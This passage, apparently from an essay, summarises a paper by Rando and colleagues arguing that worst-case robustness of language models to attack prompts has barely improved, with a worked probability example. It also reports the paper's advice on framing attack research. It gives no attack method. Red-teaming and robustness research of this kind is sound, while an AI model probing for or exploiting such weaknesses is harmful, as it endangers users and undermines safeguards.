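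Rando and colleagues make the same distinction between average and worst cases. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. If a new defence cuts the chance that a random attack prompt works from 1% to 0.1%, the risk to a user who encounters one malicious message falls tenfold. But an attacker who tries 1,000 independent prompts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, down from near certainty.

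The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument, which allows for progress that matters to ordinary users. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. The paper recommends that researchers state whether their work is meant to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. An attack that reveals an immediate danger can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, the paper recommends narrow, formal problems in which a defence can clearly fail, like those that ℓp distances once provided for images.
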